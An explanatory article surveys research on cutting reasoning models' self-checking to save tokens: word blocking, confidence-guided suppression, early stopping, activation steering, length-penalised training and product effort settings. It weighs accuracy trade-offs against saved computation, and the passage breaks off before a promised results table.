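# Risks of suppressing self-doubt in reasoning models to save computation

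## What self-doubt is in a reasoning model

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are early examples. Self-doubt is the model's questioning of its own reasoning in this text. The model often writes "wait" or "let me check", goes back over a sum, or drops one approach for another. Developers have reason to suppress self-doubt because it is slow, costs money and usually doesn't change the answer, but it occasionally catches a real mistake.

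A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token takes another round of computation, whether it belongs to the chain of thought or the answer. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) describes the usual layout of a reasoning model's output. Markers separate the thinking from the final answer, the thinking is divided into chunks that each contain an intermediate answer, and words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm" often appear between chunks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* that this kind of thinking helps because it lets the model search through several routes to an answer before settling on one.

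The benefit of the search depends heavily on the task. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) tested the model R1-VL on questions about images. On MathVerse, a set of visual mathematics problems, it scored 26.2% when they forced it to answer at once and 52.8% with its chain of thought. On AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, the scores were 79.6% and 80.3%, respectively.

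Self-doubt makes a model's responses longer. *Revisiting Overthinking in Long Chain-of-Thought from the Perspective of Self-Doubt* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen3-32B averaged 1,681 tokens per response on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 3,970 on the harder MATH-500. Each token costs money to compute and adds to the user's wait.

### A labelled trace

The chain of thought for a single question is often called a trace. The trace below is invented, and it is shorter and tidier than real ones. The model is asked how much of a drug a patient takes in total if they take 250 mg every six hours from 8:00 on Monday to 8:00 on Wednesday, with a dose at both ends. The right answer is 2,250 mg.

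| Text of the trace | What it is |
|---|---|
| Monday 8:00 to Wednesday 8:00 is 48 hours. 48 ÷ 6 = 8 doses, and 8 × 250 = 2,000 mg. | Calculation, ending in an intermediate answer (wrong) |
| Wait, let me check that. 4 × 250 = 1,000, and twice that is 2,000. Yes. | Words of doubt, then a recheck that leaves the result alone: a confirmatory check |
| Hmm, but 48 ÷ 6 counts the gaps between doses. List the doses instead: three on Monday, four on Tuesday, two on Wednesday. That makes 9. | Rethink: the approach changes from dividing to listing |
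| 9 × 250 = 2,150 mg. | Calculation, with a slip |
| Wait. 10 × 250 = 2,500, less 250 is 2,250, not 2,150. | Words of doubt, then a recheck that changes the result: a corrective check |
| Let me add it up by day: 750 + 1,000 + 500 = 2,250. | Confirmatory check |
| Wait, is that really right? Yes, 2,250 mg. | Words of doubt with no check behind them |

The check of 8 × 250 passed, but the answer was still wrong because a recheck tests only one result, and the error was in the approach. Only a rethink could fix that. Everything after the corrected total could be deleted without changing the answer. But the check that found the slip and the check that added up the doses by day look much the same until the sum is finished, so a developer who wants to delete one and keep the other can't tell them apart by wording alone.

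Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, sorted real traces in a comparable way. They cut each trace at many points, prompted the model for an answer at each one, and measured the probability it gave to the correct answer. That probability tended to jump rather than rise gradually. They called a "wait" before the jump a "rethink" and a "wait" after it a "recall". These labels depend on where the "wait" occurs, not on what the model does next, so they do not quite match the ones in the table. In the dosing trace, the jump might well come when the count reaches nine doses. The "wait" that led the model to correct its total of 2,150 would then be labeled a "recall", even though it fixed an error.

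### Words, checks, confidence and ability

People use "self-doubt" and "self-reflection" for at least four things: words of doubt, the act of checking, the model's internal confidence, and its ability to correct an error. The words are the easiest to count, so they often serve as a proxy for the others. *From Emergence to Control* (2025), for example, counts any output as self-reflective if it contains a term from a fixed list, and "wait" made up about 97.2% of the instances it found in DeepSeek-R1's output.

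A model can express doubt without checking its work, as in the last line of the dosing trace. *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) measures this by dividing the number of hedging words ("maybe", "not sure") by one plus the number of verifying phrases ("let me check", "substitute back"). A high score means the model expressed much doubt and did little about it. Hedging is still informative. Across seven reasoning models, only about a quarter of traces had no hedging words, but those were correct 96.1% of the time. Three of the seven were commercial models that show users a summary of their reasoning, so outsiders can't count the hedging words in the original.

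The word "wait" is also an imperfect sign of an error. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, planted arithmetic errors in correct working and let the open model OLMo-3 continue. Reinforcement learning (training that here rewards correct final answers) made the model more likely to write "wait" after a planted error, from 47.1% to 73.7%, but also after a passage with no error, from 19.9% to 25.4%.

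A reasoning model can check its work without writing "wait". For example, it can check an earlier product by writing "10 × 250 − 250 = 2,250". Kou and colleagues point out that counting "wait" misses this kind of reflection. They also found that OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B opens sentences with "but" and "perhaps" where related models use "wait". Their 18 training runs began with models that didn't have the habit of writing "wait". Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by a median of 42.9 points, and in 17 of the runs "wait" stayed almost absent and no other phrase on their list replaced it. These runs show that a model can become much better at mathematics without using words that express doubt, but they don't show how much checking the models did without such words.

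A model can also write a check that has no effect on its answer. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) altered numbers in the earlier steps of a trace and left a correct self-verification step intact. The model sometimes followed the check and recovered, but sometimes didn't use it and gave the wrong answer. They call such unused steps "decorative". They also measured how much changing a step shifts the probability of the final answer. By this measure, over 30% of the steps Kimi-K2.6 wrote on MATH problems had almost no effect. Most of the low-scoring steps in their sample were intermediate calculations, so this figure doesn't show how often self-checks are decorative.

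Researchers estimate a model's internal confidence, as distinct from the confidence it states, with a probe, a small classifier trained on the numbers inside the network as it runs. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave a probe pairs of reasoning traces, one right and one wrong, and it picked out the wrong one about 95% of the time. Yet the models' average stated confidence was nearly as high for the wrong traces (4.55 out of 5) as for the right ones (4.87). Only one of the models was a reasoning model. For that model, the probe reached 85%, but it did not clearly separate right from wrong traces on the *same* problem (only 14 problems allowed the comparison). It may have been detecting which problems were hard.

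The opposite mismatch also occurs. Zhang and colleagues could predict from a reasoning model's hidden states whether an intermediate answer was likely to be right, but the models kept exploring regardless. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that two large models kept writing on easy recall questions after they had become strongly confident. Some expressed doubt does reflect changes in the model's beliefs, though. In the same study, backtracking and "aha" moments appeared almost only in responses where probes detected a large shift in belief. However, *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Ribeiro, 2026) found that changes of course mid-trace are rare and usually go with *lower* accuracy. The two results are compatible if models mostly change course on problems they are already likely to get wrong.

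A model may fail to correct an error even when it is able to. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave 14 non-reasoning models the same error in two places, once in the user's message and once in the model's own reply. In one example, the model corrected the claim that 1 + 1 = 3 when the user made it, but ended its turn when the claim appeared in its own reply. Tsui defines the "blind spot" as one minus the ratio of the model's accuracy after its own error to its accuracy after the user's. It averaged 64.5%, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. The word can therefore trigger an ability the model already has, which is a reason to be careful about removing the word. The errors in that test were planted. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made unprompted and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may lack the ability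 to correct the rest.

A model can correct an error without expressing doubt. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) uses the term "implicit reflection" for cases where a model reads flawed reasoning and still reaches the right answer without acknowledging the flaw. This definition is broad enough to include a model that ignores the flawed text and solves the problem from scratch. Detecting an error internally also does not guarantee that a model will correct it. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026), probes detected a corrupted earlier step almost perfectly in all five model set-ups, one of them a reasoning mode, but did little better than chance at predicting which runs would end in a wrong answer.

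Blocking the word "wait" may not stop a model from checking its work, and it may weaken the model's ability to correct errors, so developers need to measure checking and error correction separately.

### Overthinking, and doubt that turned out to be unnecessary

Overthinking is reasoning that continues longer than necessary to solve the problem. To define it exactly, Caldarella and colleagues cut a reasoning trace after every step and force the model to answer from the steps so far. They call the earliest step at which the forced answer is correct τ, and every step after τ is overthinking. It is "verbose" if the final answer is still correct and "harmful" if the later steps have turned a correct answer into a wrong one. If R1-VL had always stopped at τ, it would have scored 68.5% on MathVerse instead of 52.8%. The higher score is an upper bound rather than a forecast, because a rule that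 stops at the first correct answer can never do worse than the full trace, and it counts lucky early guesses as correct. The rule also requires the answer key, which is why they call it "not deployable".

Other researchers define redundant reasoning differently, which affects how much text looks wasted. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) counts tokens as redundant after the model first reaches its own final answer, right or wrong, and finds that 41–52% of reasoning tokens in five models come after that point. If a model abandons that answer and later returns to it, all the reasoning in between counts as redundant. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) marks the first verifiably correct answer, but "without assuming that every subsequent token is redundant". *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems*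 (2026) counts a self-check as effective only if it correctly identifies an earlier error, so every check that confirms earlier work is ineffective by definition.

Peng and colleagues link overthinking to self-doubt, which they define as using many tokens to re-verify an answer that is already correct. This is narrower than the everyday sense of a model questioning its reasoning. They collected traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on three sets of mathematics problems and had a second language model classify each trace as overthinking with self-doubt, overthinking without it, or no overthinking. Over 80% of traces in every set showed overthinking. Traces with self-doubt made up 62% of the total on MATH-500, but only 5.9% on GSM8K and 13.5% on GSM8K-Zero, whose questions are trivially easy. Most of the overthinking on the two easier sets therefore involved excess length without self-doubt.

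Peng and colleagues give one example of self-doubt that is hard to defend as useful. The model was told that Weng did 50 minutes of babysitting yesterday and asked how many minutes she did. It considered whether the question was a trick, looked for another approach, and used 476 tokens to answer 50. Peng and colleagues attribute such behaviour to excessive deference to the user, by analogy with a theory from social psychology, but they did not test that explanation separately.

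The words "already correct" in their definition are a problem because the judging model could identify unnecessary doubt using the reference answer, which the model that wrote the trace did not have. The definition also excludes rechecks that catch errors, so the measure captures the drawbacks of doubt but not its benefits. In addition, the judge gives each whole trace one label. A single label cannot describe the dosing trace, which contains a necessary rethink and corrective check as well as some unnecessary rechecking.

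In a hypothetical example, a model answers 100 questions and gets 97 right on its first try. It then rechecks every answer, confirms the 97 and corrects the other three. In hindsight, 97 of the checks were unnecessary, but nobody could have known which ones beforehand. Medicine has the same problem with tests that come back normal, and it uses the term "premature closure" for accepting a diagnosis too soon. Whether the saved computation justifies three wrong answers depends on whether the questions are about babysitting or drug doses. A developer has to establish which checks can be removed, from which tasks, and on what evidence.

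## How developers suppress self-doubt to save computation

Published methods for shortening a chain of thought differ mainly in how they decide what to cut. They can act on the next word, the model's confidence in a provisional answer, its activations (the numbers inside the network as it runs) or the length of the whole response. None of these shows directly whether the next check would find a mistake. Even so, the methods often save between a tenth and a half of the tokens with little change in average accuracy.

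### Blocking words of doubt

Before writing each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. The software that runs the model can change those scores. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* introduced NoWait, which gives words of doubt such a low score that the model almost never writes them.

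To build the list, the researchers ran the open reasoning model QwQ-32B 32 times on AIME 2025, a difficult US school mathematics competition, and picked frequent words from its output. The list includes "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", but also "but", "maybe", "check", "verify", "other" and "any". They extended it to every token that contains one of these words and removed accidental matches by hand, such as "Ohio" for "oh". The block is always on, regardless of what the model is doing when it would otherwise use one of the words.

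A model can still check some of its work under NoWait. In one example, it discarded an invalid root and tested its solution in both original equations. Without NoWait, it had worked through essentially the same algebra five times.

The results for large models in mathematics are good. On AMC 2023, an easier competition than AIME, QwQ-32B's accuracy rose from 91.25% to 95.5% with 30% fewer tokens, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus's rose from 90% to 96% with 28% fewer. On AIME 2024 and 2025, three large models used 14–31% fewer tokens, and the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of about two points to a gain of about three. Each AIME set has 30 problems and the researchers ran it five times, so two points is three answers out of 150. They also counted a response as wrong if it reached 32,768 tokens before the reasoning ended, so some of the gains may come from responses that now finished in time.

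NoWait did worse elsewhere. On EMMA-mini, a set of hard questions that combine images and text, Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking used 60% fewer tokens, but its score fell from 34.75% to 27.5%. Smaller Qwen3 models, which were distilled (trained to imitate a larger model's output), lost more than five points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. The researchers suggest that distilled models depend on the familiar structure of a trace, and that removing its usual words disrupts their reasoning.

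Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, tried to block only the checks that change nothing. They collected a small model's solutions to 500 mathematics problems and had a larger model find the steps that review earlier work and affirm it. These "self-affirmation reflections" are roughly the checks labelled confirmatory in the dosing trace. The first words of these reflections tended to have a lower probability than those of other reflections, which suggests that the model could almost as easily have continued the solution. The method therefore blocks "wait" only when its probability is below a set threshold.

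When "wait" has a low probability, the model might not have started a check, but its answer can still be wrong. The label "affirming" doesn't show that an answer is right either, since the first recheck in the dosing trace affirmed a wrong total. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities of the two kinds of reflection overlap, so the method also blocks some useful reflections. They found that other words could still trigger a necessary check.

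They tested five models on four sets of mathematics problems. At the thresholds they highlight, the savings ranged from 8.4% for Qwen3-32B to 18.7% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and average accuracy changed by no more than 0.7 points. But the highlighted threshold differs from model to model, and a developer would have to choose one before seeing the results. A threshold chosen for one subject may not work as well in another. For a distilled 7-billion-parameter model, a threshold of 0.7 raised accuracy in mathematics by 0.7 points but cut it from 50.9% to 46.5% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. At a threshold of 0.9, three of the five models wrote slightly more on GPQA-Diamond than they had with no block.

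A third approach takes the model's confidence in its answer into account. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning for Large Reasoning Language Models via Certainty-Guided Reflection Suppression*, block trigger words such as "wait" and "but" only when the model already seems sure. At each paragraph break, the method asks for a final answer in a side computation, leaving the main trace untouched. It then measures the entropy of each token in that answer. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum when every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. The certainty score is

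C = 1 − (average entropy of the answer's tokens ÷ maximum entropy)

and the probability of blocking a trigger word is

p = max(0, (C − 0.9) ÷ 0.1).

The method lets the model write words of doubt freely at a score of 0.9 or less, blocks them half the time at 0.95, and always blocks them at 1.

A score of 0.9 is less demanding than it sounds, because the maximum entropy is that of a uniformly random choice from the whole vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a model split evenly between two one-token answers would score about 0.94, and the method would block its words of doubt about 42% of the time.

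One of their experiments shows that the score is still informative. They compared blocking guided by certainty with blocking at a fixed rate, using a distilled 7-billion-parameter model on AMC 2023.

| Blocking | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 5,861 |
| A quarter of the time | 81.7% | 3,729 |
| Half the time | 80.0% | 3,266 |
| Always | 76.7% | 2,373 |
| Guided by certainty | 88.3% | 3,406 |

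Guided blocking removed more text than blocking a quarter of the time did, without reducing accuracy. The test was small (40 problems, run three times), but the gap of 14 correct answers out of 120 between guided and constant blocking is hard to attribute to chance. It matters which checks a developer removes, and confidence helps somewhat in choosing them.

Across seven models and four benchmarks, Huang and colleagues cut token use by an average of 18.5% to 41.9%, depending on the model. QwQ-32B used 30.5% fewer tokens, and its average accuracy rose from 80.2% to 80.8%. Accuracy fell in the model with the largest reduction, from 91.3% to 87.6% on MATH-500 and from 36.2% to 32.8% on GPQA-Diamond.

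### Stopping when the answer looks stable

Dynasor-CoT ends the reasoning early instead of editing it. In *Reasoning Without Self-Doubt*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) use it to reduce "hesitation", their term for the tokens a model spends verifying an answer that is already correct. The method interrupts the model at regular intervals, asks for its current answer, and stops when several answers in a row agree. They report token savings of up to 29% with no loss of accuracy on AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and MATH-500. Hao AI Lab, which developed the method, says it needs no extra training and doesn't delay the main line of reasoning.

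Blocking a word lets the model keep reasoning, whereas stopping it early removes everything it would have written next, including any rethink. In the dosing trace, a rule that ended reasoning after two matching answers would have stopped the model just before its rethink and returned the wrong total of 2,000 mg. Requiring more matches makes this kind of error less likely but saves less computation.

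Huang and colleagues compared Dynasor with their own method and found that its results depended heavily on the type of question. Qwen3-8B kept nearly the same average accuracy (75.2% against 75.3%) with 23% fewer tokens. But on GPQA-Diamond, QwQ-32B dropped from 66.4% to 41.9% with 65.9% fewer tokens, and a distilled 7-billion-parameter model dropped from 36.2% to 22.2%, stopping after an average of only 561 tokens. This is probably because GPQA-Diamond questions have only four options, so a model can easily give the same letter several times before it has worked anything out. That is less likely on a competition problem with a numerical answer. Huang and colleagues ran these tests and chose the settings for a method that competes with their own, and a stricter stopping rule might have prevented the large drops. Fu and colleagues reported results only for mathematics.

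### Steering the activations

Banning a word often leads a model to use a different one. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, lowered the scores of words such as "wait" and "alternatively", the number of checks and changes of approach phrased in other words went up. Activation steering tries to avoid this by changing the model's internal state before it produces the words.

At each layer of the network, the model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. To find a direction for reflection, researchers collect traces, divide them into steps, and use keywords to sort the steps into those that reflect and those that don't. They then average the activations in each group and subtract:

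steering vector = average over reflective steps − average over other steps.

During generation, they add a multiple of this vector to the activations. A negative multiple makes reflection less likely, and a positive one makes it more likely.

Suppose a layer had only two numbers, which average (5, 4) in reflective steps and (2, 3) in other steps. The steering vector is the difference, (3, 1). If the first number tracked doubt and the second tracked careful algebra, subtracting the vector would reduce both. The vector includes every average difference between the two groups, and reflective steps differ from the rest in more than doubt. For example, they may come later in the trace or appear more often in hard problems.

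SEAL distinguishes three kinds of reasoning step: carrying out the solution ("execution"), checking it ("reflection") and changing approach ("transition"). Its vector is the average for execution steps minus the average for the other two kinds. The method adds this vector at the end of each step, so it suppresses changes of approach as well as checking.

SEAL provides some of the strongest evidence that suppression can improve accuracy. With ordinary random sampling, QwQ-32B's accuracy rose from 76.2% to 82.8% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, with about 12% fewer tokens, and from 91.1% to 92.5% on MATH-500 with about 13% fewer. The vector came from mathematics problems, so the LiveCodeBench result tests whether its effect transfers to another domain. Chen and colleagues also found that cutting reflection and transition as far as possible didn't always give the best accuracy.

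The gain they emphasise most is 11 points on MATH-500 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which went from 67% to 78% when it always chose the most probable next token. With sampling, the model scored 79.9% before steering and 81.6% after, so most of the 11 points made up for the poor choice of decoding method. Liu and colleagues also note that SEAL's tests capped outputs at 10,000 tokens. Under a tight cap, any method that shortens responses will allow some to finish that would otherwise have been cut off.

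*ReflCtrl* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) intervenes less, changing the activations only at the first token of each step, where the model either starts to reflect or carries on. Changing every token did more damage at high strengths, because each altered token affects all those after it. The paper's keywords were a rough guide to reflection. Measured against a language model's labels, the keywords found 59% of the places where reflection began, and 64.8% of the steps they flagged were genuine reflection. But a vector built from the language model's labels pointed in much the same direction, and steering with it gave similar results.

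The loss of accuracy from steering depended on the model. At the strongest setting, QwQ-32B used 32.4% fewer tokens on GSM8K and 20.9% fewer on MATH-500, and its accuracy fell by 0.14 and 0.34 points respectively. A distilled 14-billion-parameter model lost almost nothing on GSM8K but 2.22 points on MATH-500. A distilled 8-billion-parameter model lost 3.84 points on MATH-500, 6.4 on professional accounting questions and 7.7 on school computer science. The two larger models held steady on accounting and computer science. Within one family of distilled models, the loss on GSM8K shrank from 1.57 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.08 at 14 billion. Yan and colleagues conclude that stronger models do more redundant checking, and their data support this for the tasks they tested.

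They also divided the MATH-500 questions by how often the 8-billion-parameter model answered them correctly without steering. On the 60 hardest questions, accuracy barely changed (12.5% to 12.3%). On the 399 easiest, it fell from 98% to 94.8%, which accounts for most of the lost answers. Some of that fall may be a statistical artefact, because these questions were selected for the unsteered model's high accuracy on them. Still, the result counts against the assumption that checks on easy questions are always safe to remove.

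Steering removed other reasoning along with reflection. In a distilled 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, Yan and colleagues counted 372 fewer tokens of reflection per question and 337 fewer tokens of other reasoning, a third of that category's total. Some of those 337 tokens were probably reflection that the keywords had missed.

The reflection direction can also help predict whether a model's finished answer is correct. Yan and colleagues used it to score answers and measured how often a correct answer scored higher than an incorrect one, where chance is 0.5. The figure was 0.85 for the 14-billion-parameter model but only 0.56 for QwQ-32B. In some models, subtracting the direction may therefore weaken an internal signal of error as well as the words that express it.

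*Reflection Steering* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, August 2026) attempts to separate reflection from general reasoning. The researchers start with the usual difference of averages and filter out noise. They then average the activations over *all* steps, reflective or not, treat the result as the direction of general reasoning, and remove the part of the reflection vector that points the same way. In the two-number illustration, if general reasoning pointed along the second number, the vector (3, 1) would become (3, 0). They also test each layer separately and steer only those that respond predictably. Their method removes a share (30% at the recommended setting) of whatever the current activation contains along the reflection direction, whereas ReflCtrl subtracts a fixed amount.

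To test whether the separation mattered, Hu and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on GPQA-Diamond without it. The saving rose from 20.9% to 43.4%, but accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.2%. This fits the idea that the unseparated vector also removes useful reasoning, although 3.5 points is only seven questions out of 198. They describe their general-reasoning direction as a simple proxy and say they removed only one source of overlap.

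Hu and colleagues tested the claim that accuracy stays the same with unusual care. They checked whether the true change was likely to lie within one point either way, whereas most papers treat a small difference as no difference. On MATH-500, their method saved 21.8% of tokens and passed the test, with a change of about −0.1 points. On GPQA-Diamond, it saved 21% but failed, with an estimated change of −1.5 points and a plausible range from −4.4 to +1.2. They also fixed their protocol in advance and ran it on 500 fresh mathematics problems. The saving was 21% again, but accuracy fell by 0.6 points, and they could not rule out a loss of more than one point. Across two benchmarks and three models, all from the Qwen family, the average saving was 16.9%.

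Other researchers steer along a direction for confidence instead of reflection, which raises separate questions about overconfidence.

### Training with a length penalty

Developers can also train a model to reason more briefly. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, give a standard form of the reward with a length penalty:

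- right answer: reward = 1 − γ × length in tokens
- wrong answer: reward = 0

Here γ is a small number, chosen so that length matters much less than being right.

This reward has no explicit term for self-doubt, but it gives a right answer less credit when the model uses extra tokens to check it. Suppose γ is 1/50,000. A right answer in 4,000 tokens earns 0.92, and the same answer with an extra 500-token check earns 0.91. If the model is right 95% of the time without the check, its average reward is 0.874. The check raises that average only if it corrects more than about 1% of all answers. A check that corrects one answer in 200 lowers the average reward, so training pushes the model to drop it.

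The reward is zero for every wrong answer, whether the mistake is harmless or dangerous. Training is therefore especially likely to discourage rare checks that catch serious errors, unless the developer gives those errors extra weight. But if checks often help on one kind of problem and rarely on another, the model can learn to reserve them for the first kind, as long as both appear in training.

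Peng, Ouyang and colleagues argue that a fixed length penalty works badly for two reasons. Hard problems need long solutions, so the penalty falls most heavily on them. Also, a common training method compares each attempt with the average reward of its group, which includes wrong attempts that received zero reward. If four of 16 attempts are right and average 8,000 tokens, the method in effect compares the length of each right answer with 2,000 tokens.

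In their experiments, a plain length penalty shortened DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview's responses to GSM8K from 1,700 tokens to 224, and accuracy fell from 86.9% to 77.2%. On AIME 2025, accuracy fell from 31.1% to 27.5%. The loss in percentage points was larger on GSM8K's grade-school problems, so problem difficulty can't fully explain it. Their own version of the penalty compares the lengths of correct responses only with each other and is weaker on problems that the model often gets wrong. It shortened the average response across four benchmarks from 4,522 tokens to 3,095, while accuracy fell from 72.5% to 72.2%.

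The effect on accuracy also depends on the strength of the penalty. Liu and colleagues tested an earlier length-penalty method at four strengths on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The mildest penalty shortened outputs by 40.5% and raised average accuracy from 63.2% to 66.6%. The strongest shortened them by 50.2% but lowered accuracy to 55.9%. Both sets of training experiments used models of about 1.5 billion parameters, small by current standards, so the right strength for a large model could be quite different.

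### Effort settings in products

Many commercial products, such as Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, offer a simpler control that lets a user or developer choose a level of effort. A lower level generally means less reasoning, a faster response and a lower cost. Providers can implement this setting in several ways, such as training the model to follow an effort instruction or limiting its tokens, and outsiders often can't tell which method a provider has used.

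An effort setting controls the total amount of reasoning, so lowering it may remove part of the first attempt at the problem as well as rechecks. Huang and colleagues tested two instructions loosely comparable to lowering an effort setting. When they told Qwen3-14B to stay within a token budget, it used 16.2% fewer tokens and its average accuracy barely changed (80.3% against 80.1%). When they prompted it to skip its thinking, it used 77.3% fewer tokens and accuracy fell to 62.3%. QwQ-32B mostly kept its thinking despite the prompt to skip it, and its output was slightly longer than usual.

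### What each method chooses, and who can reverse it

Substantial evidence supports these methods. Several research groups, working with different models and techniques, cut strong models' token use by a fifth to a third while average accuracy stayed within about a point of its original level, and in some cases rose. A developer whose product solves school or competition mathematics has good reason to try them.

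Most of that evidence comes from mathematics. The rest covers graduate-level science, programming, exam questions in a few other subjects, and questions about images and video. Nearly all the tasks are short and have an answer key. Some of the exam sets include health questions, but none of the studies tested decisions about real patients, legal advice, agents that take a long series of actions in live systems, or open-ended work that nobody can mark immediately.

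For developers in those areas, the average saving matters, but so does whether the method drops checks selectively and whether users can restore them.

| Method | Does it choose which checks to drop? | Can the user undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| NoWait | No, it blocks the same words everywhere | Yes, if the user controls the software that runs the model |
| Blocking low-probability "wait" | Partly, by how likely the model was to write the word | As for NoWait |
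| Certainty-guided blocking | Yes, by confidence in the current answer | As for NoWait |
| Dynasor-CoT | It chooses when to stop, then drops everything later | Yes, by running the model on, with the same control |
| SEAL, ReflCtrl | No, they apply the same push at every step | Yes, with the same control |
| Reflection Steering | Partly, since it removes more where the reflection signal is stronger | Yes, with the same control |
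| Length penalty | Indirectly, through what paid off in training | No, except by switching to another model |
| Effort setting | Usually unclear from outside | Yes, if the product offers the setting |

Even methods that select which checks to suppress rely on a proxy for usefulness, such as confidence or the probability of a word. Some newer work instead uses experience from earlier checks, which is closer to estimating whether a check is likely to help.

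An operator can easily reverse most of these methods because they don't change the model's weights, but the person reading the answer often can't. If a hospital buys access to a model through a website, its staff can't remove a word block or a steering vector, and they may not know that there is one. They can ask the model to check its answer, but NoWait would still block the words "check" and "verify".

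## The case that most self-checks are wasted

The argument for suppression has four premises:

1. Most checks change nothing.
2. Removing them therefore changes little.
3. A developer can pick out the useless checks beforehand.
4. A benchmark would show any harm.

Researchers have measured the first premise directly. The second is ambiguous because "them" could mean the useless checks or checks in general. If it means the useless ones, the premise is true almost by definition, but a developer can act on it only if the third premise also holds. If it means checks in general, it doesn't follow from the first premise, since the few checks that change something may matter a great deal. Counting useless checks can't establish the third or fourth premise. For example, average accuracy on a benchmark can stay level while rare serious errors become more common.

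### How often a check changes anything

In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected solutions from four reasoning models on the mathematics problem sets AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and MATH-500. They split each solution into steps at the line breaks and used GPT-5 to label the steps. A step counted as reflective only if it contained explicit language about the model's own reasoning, such as "I should check". GPT-5 then sorted the reflective steps into rethinks and rechecks, and the rechecks into corrective and confirmatory ones.

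Reflective steps often made up about a third of a trace. In Qwen3-8B's traces, 40–58% of the reflective steps were rechecks. Across the problem sets, 85–95% of rechecks confirmed the earlier result. All four models had their highest share of reflective steps on MATH-500, even though it is easier than AIME. However, Qwen3-8B's traces were about three times as long on AIME 2024 as on MATH-500, so it probably still wrote more checks per problem on AIME.

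A human expert independently labelled 1,000 of the reflective steps and agreed with GPT-5 on 88.7% of them. The expert found 518 rethinks, 428 confirmatory rechecks and 54 corrective rechecks, so about 11% of the rechecks were corrective.

GPT-5 was instructed to label a recheck "confirmatory" unless it replaced a wrong result with a right one. The label therefore includes rechecks that introduced an error or missed an existing one, like the first recheck in the dosing trace, so the 85–95% figure doesn't mean that the earlier work was right that often.

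Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, got a similar result with a different method. They used a language model to find every candidate answer in traces from eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, and compared each candidate with the next. Over 90% of the reflections between candidates did not change the answer. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Their method counts only changes to a complete answer, so it leaves out any check that fixes an intermediate sum before the first answer appears. That may be why they found a smaller share of corrections than Long and colleagues did.

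The share of self-checks that correct an error may be higher in other kinds of problem. *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* used tasks such as finding the longest shortest path in a network, where a model has to keep track of many connections. In most cases, fewer than 30% of self-checks found an earlier error. That figure is only an upper limit, and a different model did the labelling, but the corrective share could still be well above 15%.

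Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked inside nine models instead of relying on the text. They estimated the probability each model gave to the correct answer at every step, and picked out steps where the estimate had levelled off but the model kept writing. In 314 traces with such steps, the answer the model had settled on never changed during them. When the researchers replaced the text of these steps with other text, accuracy stayed essentially the same. This supports the first two premises for these steps, but the researchers chose the steps because the probability barely moved, and they needed the correct answer to measure that probability.

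### Blocking checks that rarely found errors

Long and colleagues also built a method that blocks a recheck only if similar rechecks rarely found errors in the past. They ran the model on older AIME and AMC problems and had GPT-5 find the places where the model began a recheck. They stored about 10,000 of these episodes, each with its surrounding text and a label for whether the recheck had corrected anything.

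When the model later works on a new problem, a small classifier looks for sentences that begin a recheck. If it finds one, a text search retrieves the 30 stored episodes that best match the words and symbols just before that sentence. The method then calculates

P = retrieved episodes in which the recheck was unnecessary ÷ 30

and blocks the recheck if P is above 0.8. Suppose the model has just differentiated a quadratic and writes "let me check". If 27 of the 30 similar rechecks had merely confirmed the result, P is 0.9 and the method blocks the new one. If only 22 had, P is 0.73 and the recheck goes ahead. The method can still block a recheck when five of the 30 similar ones had caught an error.

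To block a recheck, the software inserts a sentence into the trace stating that the result needs no further checking and the model will go on to the next step. A weaker phrase, "No need to check", could lead the model to attempt the same recheck repeatedly. The method is meant to leave rethinks alone. If the result is wrong, the inserted sentence both removes a check and adds a false assurance to the text from which the model continues.

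Long and colleagues tested the method on three of the models, using the original four problem sets and a fifth, Olympiad Bench. For comparison, they also tried blocking every recheck that the classifier detected. The table gives averages over the five sets.

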